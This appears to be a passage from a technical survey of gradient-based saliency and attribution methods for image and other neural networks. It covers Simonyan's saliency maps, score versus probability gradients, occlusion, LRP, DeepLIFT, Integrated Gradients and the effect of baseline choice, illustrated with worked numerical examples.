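Bhusal and colleagues write that adversarially trained networks typically get higher removal scores. For plain gradients, the scores barely changed on two of the three data sets, so people's ratings rose a lot without a comparable rise in measured faithfulness. The claim fits Integrated Gradients better. This method averages gradients along a path from a baseline, and its scores improved on both sets of photographs.

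The removal scores are uncertain. Sarpong and Commey point out that images with pixels removed usually lie far from real data, where the network is extrapolating. This makes it particularly hard to compare standard and robust networks, because robust training changes how a network extrapolates.

Part of the cleaner look also comes from the kind of attack used in training. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. The worst such attack changes the output by about that amount times the sum of the absolute derivatives, as in the calculation with 150,000 inputs. Training against it therefore favours a small sum. The gradients (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same length, but their sums are 7 and 5, so training favours the second, which has only one non-zero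 entry.

Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, under a closely related form of training. In experiments with deeper networks, maps also became sparser, with more entries close to zero. Training against attacks that limit the overall length of the change didn't have this effect. The choice of attack can thus affect how tidy a map looks, and a tidy map doesn't necessarily mean that the network recognises objects as people do.

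Noise in a sensitivity map may also accurately reflect the network. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) observe that image networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, which makes their gradients noisy. A smoothed explanation is easier to read but effectively describes a smoother substitute for the network. They call the resulting discrepancy an "explanation gap".

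A map that looks meaningful doesn't necessarily show what the network responds to, because there are countless perceptually meaningful ways to make an image look more like a given class, as *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) notes. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey of adversarial robustness, had already warned that claims about robust networks seeing more like people rested mostly on visualisations.

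A later behavioural test supports that warning. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) generated images that two robust classifiers confidently assigned to different classes. Across 10,080 judgments of 1,008 such images, people classified the images consistently, but individual networks agreed with them mostly at chance level. Because the images were chosen to make the networks disagree, the results don't measure performance on ordinary photographs. They do show that networks known for human-looking gradients can still draw class boundaries in very different places than people do.

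## Saliency maps for image networks, 2013

Convolutional networks became the dominant method for image recognition after 2012, when one won the ImageNet challenge by a wide margin. They pass a photograph through many layers of small filters. Early filters respond to edges and colours, and later ones to things like dog faces or wheels. The last layer computes the class scores. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made sensitivity maps, which they called image-specific class saliency maps, for a convolutional network they had trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

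### From a linear score to a picture

Simonyan and colleagues started with a linear score for class c,

S_c(I) = w·I + b,

where I is the image as a list of pixel values, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. For this score, they argued, the size of a weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is not linear, so they replaced it with its first-order Taylor expansion around the image I₀. This is the linear function that has the same value and the same slopes at that image. Its weights are the derivatives of S_c at I₀, so they differ from image to image.

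Even in the linear case, "importance" overstates what a large weight shows, because the weight can belong to a suppressor variable or to a black pixel that adds nothing to the score. Under their second interpretation, which is closer to the definition, the pixels with large derivatives are those that need to change least to affect the score most. They then wrote that one can expect such pixels to correspond to the object's location, which is a guess about how networks behave and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

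The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network and pick a class, usually the one with the highest score.
2. Use one backward pass to get the derivative of its score with respect to the red, green and blue value of every pixel.
3. Drop the signs.
4. For each pixel, keep the largest of the three numbers.
5. Do the same for ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image and average the ten maps.

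Steps 3 to 5 discard information. If a pixel's derivatives for its three colours are +0.05, −0.05 and 0, the map shows 0.05, although brightening all three colours equally wouldn't change the score. A pixel with a derivative of 0.04 for each colour gets a lower value, 0.04, although brightening each colour by one unit raises the score by 0.12. Averaging the crops after dropping the signs also hides cases where their derivatives have opposite signs, as squaring the derivatives did for brain scans. These losses matter little if the aim is to find the object.

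### From the map to a box

Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to enter the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where entrants had to name an object in each image and draw a box around it. Entrants had five guesses per image, and a guess counted only if both the class and the box were right. Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network only on class labels, not object locations.

They expected that a map might mark only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used colour to find the rest. They took the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as a sample of the object's colours and the 30% with the lowest saliency as a sample of the background's. A standard segmentation program called GraphCut then used these samples to assign every pixel to the object or the background. They kept the largest connected patch of object pixels and drew the box around it.

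The method had an error of 46.4%. The winner, which was trained on images with boxes, had an error of 29.9%. Simonyan and colleagues' entry from the previous year was also trained with boxes and had an error of 50.0% on the same data, so 46.4% was a good result for a method trained without them.

Some of these errors have nothing to do with the maps. On validation images, the network's five best guesses missed the correct class 17.7% of the time. The box was right in about 54% of the test images. If the validation rate also held there, the network named the object in about 82% of them, and roughly two thirds of the correctly named objects got a good box.

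An accurate box shows that the pixels with the largest derivatives mostly had the object's colours. This is evidence against some shortcuts, since a network that recognised boats only by the water around them would have produced poor boxes. But it is little evidence of how the network recognised the object. If one network identifies a brown dog by its ears and another by its muzzle, both maps mark brown pixels, the colour step extends both to the whole dog, and the boxes are identical.

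An accurate map can also produce a wrong bounding box. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, give the example of a network that recognises horses by a watermark in the training images. An accurate map would highlight the watermark, which would count as an error in the localisation challenge. They add that finding the object doesn't necessarily explain the network's output. They were writing about Grad-CAM, a later method that uses gradients at one of the last layers to make a coarse heatmap, but the point applies equally to the maps of 2013.

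### What changed after 2010

Simonyan and colleagues cited Baehrens and colleagues in one sentence, saying they had applied a similar technique to "Bayesian classification". That description fits the Gaussian process examples but omits the mimic, which a convolutional network doesn't need because it has its own gradients.

The maps also left out the sign of the gradient. In the mutagenicity study, the sign distinguished substructures that cause mutations from those that prevent them. In a photograph, it only shows whether making a pixel brighter would raise the score, which may depend on whether the dog is dark or light. Dropping the sign is reasonable for finding the dog, but for the handwritten digits it would have made the strokes to add look the same as the strokes to erase.

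Simonyan and colleagues treated the gradient as a picture of where the object is, whereas Baehrens and colleagues had treated it as a direction in which to change the input.

### Scores and probabilities

The third change was to differentiate the class score S_c instead of the class probability P_c. Simonyan and colleagues justified using the score only for another technique in the same paper, which generates an image to show what the network has learned about a class. It starts with a blank image and adjusts the pixels to maximise S_c, with a penalty on extreme pixel values. Lowering the scores of other classes can also raise P_c, and they found the images less clear when they maximised P_c instead.

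The two gradients are closely related. Since P_c is e^(S_c) divided by the sum of e^(S_k) over all classes k, its logarithm is S_c minus the logarithm of that sum. Differentiating gives

∇log P_c = ∇S_c − Σ P_k ∇S_k.

The gradient of the log-probability is therefore the gradient of the class's own score minus the probability-weighted average of the score gradients for all classes. Multiplying by P_c gives the gradient of P_c itself. *ECSEL* (2026) derives the same relation for a classifier built from equations and explains that a feature makes a class more probable only if it raises that class's score by more than the weighted average across all classes.

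Suppose a network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.7 for "dog", 0.25 for "cat" and 0.05 for "car", and two pixels have these derivatives:

| Pixel | Dog score | Cat score | Car score | Log-probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the fur | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.04 |
| On the muzzle | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.225 |

The fur pixel ranks first on the map of the dog score, but it raises the cat score just as much, so it has little effect on the decision between them. The muzzle pixel matters more. The score is arguably better for locating the dog, because the fur is part of the dog, but the probability is better for explaining why the network chose "dog" over "cat".

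### Adding the same function to every score

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raised a more fundamental objection to score gradients. Adding the same function g(x) of the image x to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, whatever the function is, but it changes every score gradient by ∇g.

Suppose a network has one input x and two classes, whose scores are 3x and x. Adding g(x) = −3x to both scores gives a second network with scores 0 and −2x. The first score exceeds the second by 2x in both networks, so their probabilities are identical for every input. Yet the gradient of the first score is 3 in the first network and 0 in the second, so a saliency map would mark x as important in the first and irrelevant in the second. The gradient of the first class's log probability, log P₁, is 2P₂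 in both.

Training doesn't determine which version is right, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas demonstrated the problem on a real image network by adding the same term to every score. The term depended on one corner of the image and left the probabilities unchanged. Grad-CAM maps computed from the scores then highlighted that corner whatever the image showed, while maps computed from the probabilities stayed the same.

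That was a deliberate manipulation. Ordinary networks often have score gradients that visibly follow the object, and Srinivas and Fleuret wanted to know why, given that training permits almost any gradient. Their answer starts from the fact that one can also interpret the scores as a model of the images themselves. Let

p(x, c) = e^(S_c(x)) / Z

be the density of images x of class c, where Z is a constant that makes the total equal 1. Bayes' rule then gives back the ordinary softmax probabilities. Under this interpretation, the score gradient shows how to make the image more typical of its class. It splits into two parts:

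∇S_c = ∇log P_c + ∇log p(x).

The first part concerns the decision between the classes. The second, which g changes, concerns how common such an image is, regardless of class.

Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that score gradients look meaningful when this hidden model of images resembles the real distribution. To test this, they trained four versions of a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In one they improved the match with a technique called score matching, in another they made it worse, and in a third they only penalised large gradients. They then generated images from each network by following its score gradients and checked how often a separately trained network recognised the intended class:

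| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Better match with real images | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Worse match | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The saliency maps showed a similar pattern when the researchers replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest. The networks with a better match or penalised gradients kept their accuracy best, and the network with the worse match did worst.

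Srinivas and Fleuret also used the maps from all four networks to choose which pixels to replace for the standard network. Maps from the better-matched and penalised networks identified the standard network's dispensable pixels more reliably than its own gradients did. They took this as support for their hypothesis, but it is odd to say that a second network's gradients explain the first one better than its own do. More probably, those maps located the object better, which improves results on the removal test.

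The hypothesis explains the differences between the four networks fairly well. It is less convincing for ordinary networks, because the standard network's hidden model gave noisy images a higher density than real ones. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledged that they didn't know why ordinary training would produce a good match.

They advised practitioners to avoid score gradients, but they also showed that the gradient of the loss, which is minus the log-probability of the correct class, is not fully reliable either. Adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to the loss changes it by at most 0.001 but can change its derivative by up to 10. This objection is weaker than the one to score gradients. The altered network would respond differently to tiny changes in x, and the derivative would correctly measure that, whereas the networks with scores 3x and 0 respond to x identically even though their score gradients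 differ.

### What to use instead of a single score

Later work has mostly debated whether to use the gradient of a class's score or of its probability. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour probabilities, because the gradient of the correct class's probability is enough to calculate an input's effect on the training loss, but the gradient of its score alone isn't. They make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, which may do better with scores when the network is so confident that the probability's gradient is close to zero.

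They also suggested log-probabilities as a third option but saw hardly any difference in their Grad-CAM maps. This is expected, since ∇log P_c is ∇P_c divided by P_c, which is a single number for the whole image. Taking the logarithm doesn't help with confident decisions either, because both gradients approach zero as P_c approaches 1.

Another option is to explain the difference between two class scores. Any function added to both scores cancels out, so in the example the difference has a gradient of 2 for both networks, and this gradient doesn't shrink as the network becomes more confident. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses this difference to measure how much visual concepts favour one class over another, and *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) uses it for heatmaps. The user has to choose the second class,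 which is more natural for "why a dog and not a cat?" than for "why a dog?" among 1,000 classes.

Using the probability has a similar effect automatically. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows that a Grad-CAM map of a probability is a weighted sum of such differences, one for each of the other classes, with more weight on the more probable classes. It also reports that most methods still use scores and describes the choice between scores and probabilities as unsettled.

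Experimental results are mixed on whether scores or probabilities work better. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) found that scores did worse than probabilities in all nine combinations of data set and network, using a method that adds up gradients along a path of images. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), the better choice for gradient methods varied, but scores were better for localisation. The localisation result fits the fur example, where the score map included parts of the dog that didn't help to distinguish it from a cat.

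### Deconvolutional networks

In the same year, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, worked backwards through a network in a different way. They wanted to see which pattern in an image had activated a particular unit. They kept that unit's activation, set all others in the layer to zero, and passed the result down to the pixels through a deconvolutional network, which reverses each operation:

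- Pooling keeps only the largest value in each small region. The reverse step puts the value back where it came from, using positions recorded on the way up.
- Rectification sets negative values to zero. The reverse step does the same to the signal on its way down.
- Filtering applies the learned filters. The reverse step applies flipped versions of them.

They used the pictures to find flaws in the first two layers of the 2012 winner's design, and made the network more accurate with smaller, more closely spaced filters.

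Simonyan and colleagues showed that a backward pass for the gradient treats pooling and filtering in the same way, and differs only at the rectification step. The gradient passes through a unit if the unit was active on the way up. The deconvolutional network ignores this and passes on any positive signal:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value before rectification | 2 | −1 | 3 |
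| Signal coming down | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Passed on by the gradient | −0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Passed on by the deconvolutional network | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

They called this a slight difference and described gradient methods as a generalisation of the deconvolutional network. But unit 2 was inactive, so a small change to its input has no effect on the output, and the deconvolutional network passes its signal on anyway. It also drops the negative signal from unit 1. In a network with many rectification layers these differences add up, and the result is no longer a derivative of anything in the network. (Guided backpropagation, a later method, applies both rules and would pass on only the 0.6.)

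### Covering part of the image

Zeiler and Fergus also asked whether a network recognises an object or just its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network predicted "tennis ball" instead.

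The test also showed that the decision doesn't necessarily depend on what the strongest feature responds to. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct class depended most on a wheel. In another, the strongest feature responded to people's faces, but the probability depended on a dog. The published maps cover only three images, so they don't show how often networks rely on the object.

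Occlusion measures the effect of a large change to a group of pixels, which is closer to what people usually mean when they ask whether part of an image matters. It is much slower than a gradient map, since testing the square at 28 × 28 positions takes 784 runs of the network. Like other methods that omit one thing at a time, it can miss redundant evidence.

The grey square is a problem because photographs rarely contain one. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of explanation methods for microscope images of tissue, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) warn that a plain patch looks nothing like tissue and distorts the result.

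Researchers still use the basic idea. In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They replaced the object the robot was supposed to handle with the image's average colour and measured how much the model's internal state changed. The change grew through the early and middle layers and shrank in the late ones, which they interpreted as a loss of visual information just before the model chooses an action. They call the measure a heuristic. As with the grey square, some of the change may be a reaction to the strange patch.

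### Plain gradients in 2025 and 2026

Textbooks still cover plain gradient maps. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, correctly explains that a small change to a high-gradient pixel would change the prediction most, but then describes such a pixel as one the network is "looking at". According to the preface, an AI model condensed the book from online course notes that were also AI-written, so the phrase may reflect how people usually talk about these maps.

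An experiment in the same chapter shows why the interpretation can mislead. Birchfield trained a small network to tell cats from cars, with a white square in the top-left corner of every car image. The network learned to rely on the square, and its accuracy was 98% on test images with the square and 63% on images without it. The saliency map peaked inside the square in 96% of the marked images. It also peaked in the same area in 56% of the unmarked images, where that corner contained nothing special.

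The result is reasonable as a sensitivity, because making that corner white would push the network's answer towards "car". It makes little sense to say that the network was looking at a square that wasn't there. Grad-CAM peaked in that corner in 92% of the unmarked images, which is why Birchfield considers it the more trustworthy detector.

In one of the chapter's exercises, students compare the map of the raw score with the map of the probability. This network has one score and a sigmoid, so the maps differ only in overall size, as they did for the two-input classifier. Srinivas and Fleuret's objection doesn't apply here either, because there is no second score to add the same function to.

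Innani and colleagues describe gradient methods as identifying the pixels that most influence a prediction, but warn that the gradient is correlational and not causal. The warning is useful for a pathologist who might mistake a highlighted region for a cause of the disease. It isn't quite right about the network, because the gradient does describe the effect of a very small change to the input. But the gradient doesn't establish what would happen if the whole region were removed, and they recommend perturbation tests for that.

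Other researchers use plain gradients mainly as a cross-check. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied programs that learn to play Atari games. They made their main maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the inputs layer by layer, and repeated key results with plain gradients and two other methods. They worried that people would invent stories to fit a few striking pictures, and cited a 2020 finding by Atrey and colleagues that researchers had tested only 7% of such interpretations experimentally.

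They added up the map values for each object in the game, such as the ball or the paddle, rather than judging single maps by eye. They tracked these totals on a fixed set of images during training, so any change had to come from the network. They also changed the game, for example by recolouring the bricks in Breakout, to check whether the program's play depended on the objects the maps highlighted.

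## A confident decision whose gradient is zero

Baehrens and colleagues described a case in which their method gives no explanation. The data form three clusters in a horizontal row. The two outer clusters belong to one class and the middle cluster belongs to the other, so only the horizontal coordinate matters for the class. At the centre of the middle cluster, where the classifier is most confident, the gradient is zero for both coordinates, so it doesn't show that the horizontal one determines the class.

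### Three clusters in a row

A simple formula reproduces the problem. Let a be the horizontal coordinate and b the vertical one, with the outer clusters at a = −3 and a = 3, and let the probability of the middle class be

p = exp(−a²).

The value of p is 1 at a = 0 and about 0.0001 at the centres of the outer clusters. The derivative with respect to a is −2a exp(−a²), which is zero at a = 0 because p has its maximum there. The derivative with respect to b is zero everywhere.

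The zero is correct as a derivative. Moving a from 0 to 0.1 lowers p only to 0.99. But moving it to 0.83 lowers p to 0.5, and any further increase changes the decision.

Few points lie exactly at the maximum. At a = 0.1 the gradient is about (−0.2, 0), which ranks the inputs correctly, and at a = −0.1 it is about (0.2, 0). Near the maximum, the gradient is therefore short, and its direction depends on which side the point is on.

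To deal with the zero, Baehrens and colleagues went back to what an explanation vector is for. It points in the direction in which a small step of fixed length raises the probability of the other class the most. When the gradient is zero, the second-order term of the Taylor expansion determines this direction. That term depends on the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. At the centre, the Hessian of 1 − p is

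diag(2, 0),

with a 2 for a, a 0 for b, and zeros off the diagonal. A step of length r at an angle θ to the horizontal axis therefore raises 1 − p by about r² cos² θ. This is largest for a horizontal step, and it makes no difference whether the step goes left or right. The Hessian picks out a as the relevant input but gives no direction, which is the right answer here, since the other class lies on both sides.

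The remedy fails if the top of the curve is flatter. With p = exp(−a⁴), the second derivatives at the centre are all zero too. If a classifier gives a probability of exactly 1 throughout the middle cluster, derivatives of every order are zero there. Baehrens and colleagues acknowledged that their method cannot give a meaningful explanation in flat regions. As a fallback, they suggested a Parzen mimic with wider bumps, which produces non-zero vectors at points not too far from the boundary. But it doesn't help at the centre of this example. Because the clusters on both sides are equal, the local means of both classes are at a = 0 whatever the width, so the vector between them is zero.

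The Hessian is also a poor fit for image networks. With 150,000 inputs it has 22.5 billion entries, although its main direction can be found without storing it. The bigger problem is that many networks consist of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, explain that such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and is linear within each. The second derivatives of its class scores are therefore zero almost everywhere. With two classes, the probability does have nonzero second derivatives, but they come only from the sigmoid, and their main direction is again the gradient of the score.

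### Flat probabilities and flat scores

Often the gradient is close to zero for a simpler reason, which is that the classifier is already so confident that its probability can hardly rise further. At a = 3, b = 0, the earlier two-input classifier's probability was close to 1, though its score was still rising as steeply as anywhere else. Differentiating the score instead avoids this problem, but it is open to the objections to score gradients.

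That doesn't work for the middle cluster. Suppose a classifier computes the score 5 − 5a² and puts it through the sigmoid. At a = 0 the probability is 0.993, but the score is at its maximum, so the gradients of the score and the probability are both zero.

The score can also be flat over a whole region. If a network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − a), its score rises until a = 1 and then stays at 1. At a = 2 the derivative is zero, even though reducing a to 0 would reduce the score from 1 to 0.

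| Score | Input (a, b) | Gradient of the probability | Gradient of the score | Second derivative of the score in a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a − b | (3, 0) | (0.005, −0.002) | (2, −1) | 0 |
| 5 − 5a² | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | −10 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − a) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Researchers use the word saturation whenever small changes to an input that matters barely affect the output. The table separates these cases because they need different fixes. Switching to the score fixes the first case, and second derivatives fix the second, but the third requires information from points further from the input.

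Sarpong and Commey give a smooth example, the function 1 − e^(−5x). Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the derivative at x = 1 is only 0.034.

### Gradient times input and relevance propagation

One of the simplest later methods, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the value of its input. For a linear score with no constant term, the products are exactly the terms that add up to the score. For other functions, the sum of the products is a first-order estimate of how much the output differs from the output for an all-zero input. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes gradient times input as an attribution method with an implicit baseline of zero.

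At the centre of the middle cluster, gradient × input gives a score of 0 for a, because both the gradient and the input are 0. The implicit baseline is the same as the input, so there is no difference to explain. At a = 0.1 the product is −0.02, while the actual difference in output from a = 0 is −0.01.

The product is the same in centimetres and millimetres, because the value in millimetres is ten times as large and the derivative is a tenth as large. But it changes if the origin of the scale moves. If someone records the horizontal coordinate as a + 3, the input a = 0.1 becomes 3.1 and the derivative stays the same, so the product changes from −0.02 to −0.61. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit also shifts the origin, so these attributions depend on the temperature scale.

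Sebastian Bach and colleagues published layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015, and one of them, Klaus-Robert Müller, had also worked on the 2010 paper. LRP starts with the value of the output, which it calls relevance, and passes it back through the network. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed to its sum. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 2 and received 3 from one unit and −1 from another. Different versions of LRP divide the 2 differently:

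| Rule | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 3 | −1 |
| γ rule, doubling positive weights | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| α1β0 rule, positive contributions only | 2 | 0 |

A fourth version, the ε rule, adds a small constant to the sum to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. Higgs and colleagues consider the α1β0 rule reasonable for finding evidence for a class, but less suitable for weather and climate, where the balance between opposing effects often matters.

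Wang and colleagues report that the ε rule gives the same result as gradient times input, up to a scaling factor, if one ignores its small constant. Sarpong and Commey limit this to ReLU networks without biases, the constants that units add to their sums. LRP with this rule therefore has the same difficulty with the middle cluster. A network with the right shape is

1 − ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a),

which is highest at a = 0 and falls on both sides. At a = 0 both ReLUs output zero, so the whole score of 1 comes from the bias and a receives no relevance. This is an accurate account of how the network arrived at the number 1, but it doesn't reveal that the network would have arrived at another number for any other a.

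Biases can matter a lot in practice. According to Wang and colleagues, relatively few units are active in the deep layers of a network, which shrinks the gradient and leaves more of the output to the biases. They cite a finding that the biases' part of the output alone classified more than 30% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly. This is possible because the image determines which units are active, and therefore which biases reach the output. Srinivas and Fleuret's FullGrad method adds the biases' contributions to gradient times input so that the total equals the output. For the small network above, it would attribute the whole score to the bias, which is correct but not much help.

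### From a baseline to the input

Two methods from 2017 let the user choose the baseline. One is DeepLIFT, by Avanti Shrikumar, Peyton Greenside and Anshul Kundaje. It runs the network on both the baseline and the input, and replaces each derivative in the chain rule with the change in a unit's output divided by the change in that unit's input.

To apply this to the middle cluster, split p = exp(−a²) into two steps, u = a² and p = exp(−u), and take a = 3 as the baseline. Going from the baseline to the input, a falls by 3 and u falls by 9, so the first ratio is 3. As u falls by 9, p rises by 0.9999, so the second ratio is −0.111. Multiplying the two ratios by the change in a gives

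3 × (−0.111) × (−3) = 0.9999.

DeepLIFT therefore attributes the whole change in p to a. The ordinary chain rule gives zero because the derivative of a² at a = 0 is zero.

The other method is Integrated Gradients, by Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan. It follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the derivative for each input along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in that input:

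IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. This follows from the chain rule. At any point on the line, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum over all inputs of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating this rate along the line gives the total change in the output, and each term in the sum integrates to the attribution of one input.

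From the baseline (3, 3) to the input (0, 0), both coordinates fall together. The derivatives with respect to a along the way are:

| a | p | Derivative with respect to a |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0001 | −0.0007 |
| 2 | 0.018 | −0.073 |
| 1 | 0.368 | −0.736 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The curve is flat at both ends and steep in between. The exact integral gives an attribution of 1 − e^(−9), or about 0.9999, for *a* and zero for *b*, although *b* changed just as much.

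In practice, a program averages the gradient at a limited number of points. With three points, at a = 2, 1 and 0, the attribution for a is 0.81, and with six points it is 0.96. Completeness requires a total of 0.9999, so a total well short of that means the program used too few points. With a single point, at the input, the result is zero. Gradient times input is this one-point version with a baseline of zero.

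Integrated Gradients typically evaluates the gradient at 20 to 300 points, according to Sarpong and Commey, so it takes far more computation than DeepLIFT, which needs about as much as a single gradient. But its attributions depend only on the function the network computes. DeepLIFT and LRP follow the network's internal steps, so they can give different attributions for two networks with identical outputs.

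### What the choice of baseline decides

With the baseline (0, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns zero to both features, because only b changes between the baseline and the input, and p doesn't depend on b. This is correct, since the attributions explain the difference in p between the two points. The baseline also lies at the centre of the middle class, so p is 1 at both.

The common default baselines have the same problem. Many programs use an input of all zeros, and another popular choice is the average of the data. If the outer clusters are equally large, the average value of *a* is 0, so both defaults assign zero attribution to *a* for this input. The attribution is nonzero only if the user chooses a baseline outside the middle cluster, which requires some knowledge of where the other class is.

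Wang and colleagues describe two ways to avoid choosing a single baseline by hand. Expected Gradients averages the attributions over many baselines drawn from data. If a third of the data lies at the centre of each cluster, the attribution for *a* is 0.67, the difference between this input's probability and the average probability. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients uses the nearest input with a different label as the baseline. The attribution for *a* is then 0.5, because *p* falls from 1 to 0.5 on the way to the boundary. Baehrens and colleagues had left a similar idea for future work: explanations that use the distance to the decision boundary, which they expected to need a lot of computation.

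If the baseline for an image is black, the image's black pixels match it and get zero attribution, so a map for a black dog can miss most of the dog. In tables, zero often has a meaning of its own. For instance, an income of zero is very different from an unknown income.

Even when every baseline is sensible, the results can differ widely. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Antonios Mamalakis and colleagues, in which a network estimated the global average temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. They explained the network's output for 2022 with three baselines:

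- Compared with a map of 0°C everywhere, the tropics and subtropics contributed most, which mainly shows that they are warm.
- Compared with the average for 1850 to 1880, land and mid-latitude oceans stood out, which shows where warming had raised the estimate.
- Compared with 2025, which was 0.3°C warmer, the attributions were small everywhere.

The attributions also depend on the path from the baseline to the input. Sarpong and Commey use the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). The straight line from (0, 0) attributes 1/2 to each input. Raising x₁ first and then x₂ attributes 0 to x₁, because raising it has no effect while x₂ is 0, and 1 to x₂. Both results satisfy completeness, which only requires the attributions to sum to 1 here.

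Sarpong and Commey classify attribution methods by five choices of this kind: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path, how the input is perturbed, and the rule for passing a quantity back through a network. They conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices. In their view, a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same choices.

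They also argue that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers present the result as the only correct one or don't report the baseline. This argument is convincing for the climate study, where each baseline corresponds to a question someone might ask. It is less convincing for photographs, since few people have a question that involves an all-black image.

### Two different questions

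Higgs and colleagues argue that sensitivity and attribution methods answer different questions, so neither is a failed attempt at the other. In the middle cluster, the gradient correctly indicates that a small measurement error couldn't change the decision, while an attribution of 1 for a could easily suggest that it could. But the attribution, unlike the gradient, explains why the input belongs to the middle class and not to an outer one. Neither shows which way to move a, since baselines at −3 and 3 give the same attribution.

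Sundararajan and his co-authors had presented the zero gradient as a defect. They required that if an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. Confusingly, they called this property "sensitivity", although plain gradients lack it. For example, p rises from almost 0 at the baseline (3, 0) to 1 at the input (0, 0), where the gradient is zero. But the requirement refers to a baseline, and a derivative has none, so the failure only shows that a gradient isn't an attribution. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless include plain gradients in their table of attribution methods, without a mark for this property.

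This defence works for the derivative as mathematics, but not for every use people have made of it. Baehrens and colleagues wanted to find the features that most influenced a particular decision, and at the centre of the middle cluster their vector misses the only feature that matters. They themselves treated this as a limitation. Simonyan and colleagues similarly used the size of the gradient to measure a pixel's importance. For anyone who uses a gradient map to find the reasons for a decision, the map fails when it gives a decisive input a value of zero, whatever the method is called.

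### A comparison on the Lorenz system

To see how much the difference matters in practice, Higgs and colleagues used the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection:

- dx/dt = 10(y − x)
- dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
- dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The state (x, y, z) traces a butterfly-shaped path. It circles within one wing for a while, then crosses to the other at irregular intervals. Small changes have little effect inside a wing, but near the crossing they can determine which wing the state enters next.

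They trained a small ReLU network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead. Its outputs are quantities rather than classes, but their derivatives work the same way. The network explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data.

Because the equations are known, Higgs and colleagues could calculate how the true future state responds to a small change in the present one. They used these true derivatives to build three references. For plain gradients, the reference was the derivatives themselves. For gradient times input and LRP, they multiplied the derivatives by the state, and for Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, they integrated the derivatives along a path from a baseline. They compared seven methods with the references and with each other at 500 states.

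The methods fell into the same three groups. These are some of the correlations between them:

| Methods compared | With signs | Sizes only |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input and LRP (ε or γ rule) | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Gradient times input and LRP (α1β0 rule) | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Plain gradients and the group with gradient times input and LRP | −0.08 to 0.02 | up to 0.35 |

With the α1β0 rule excluded, the sizes correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference for a method's own group, but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched reference.

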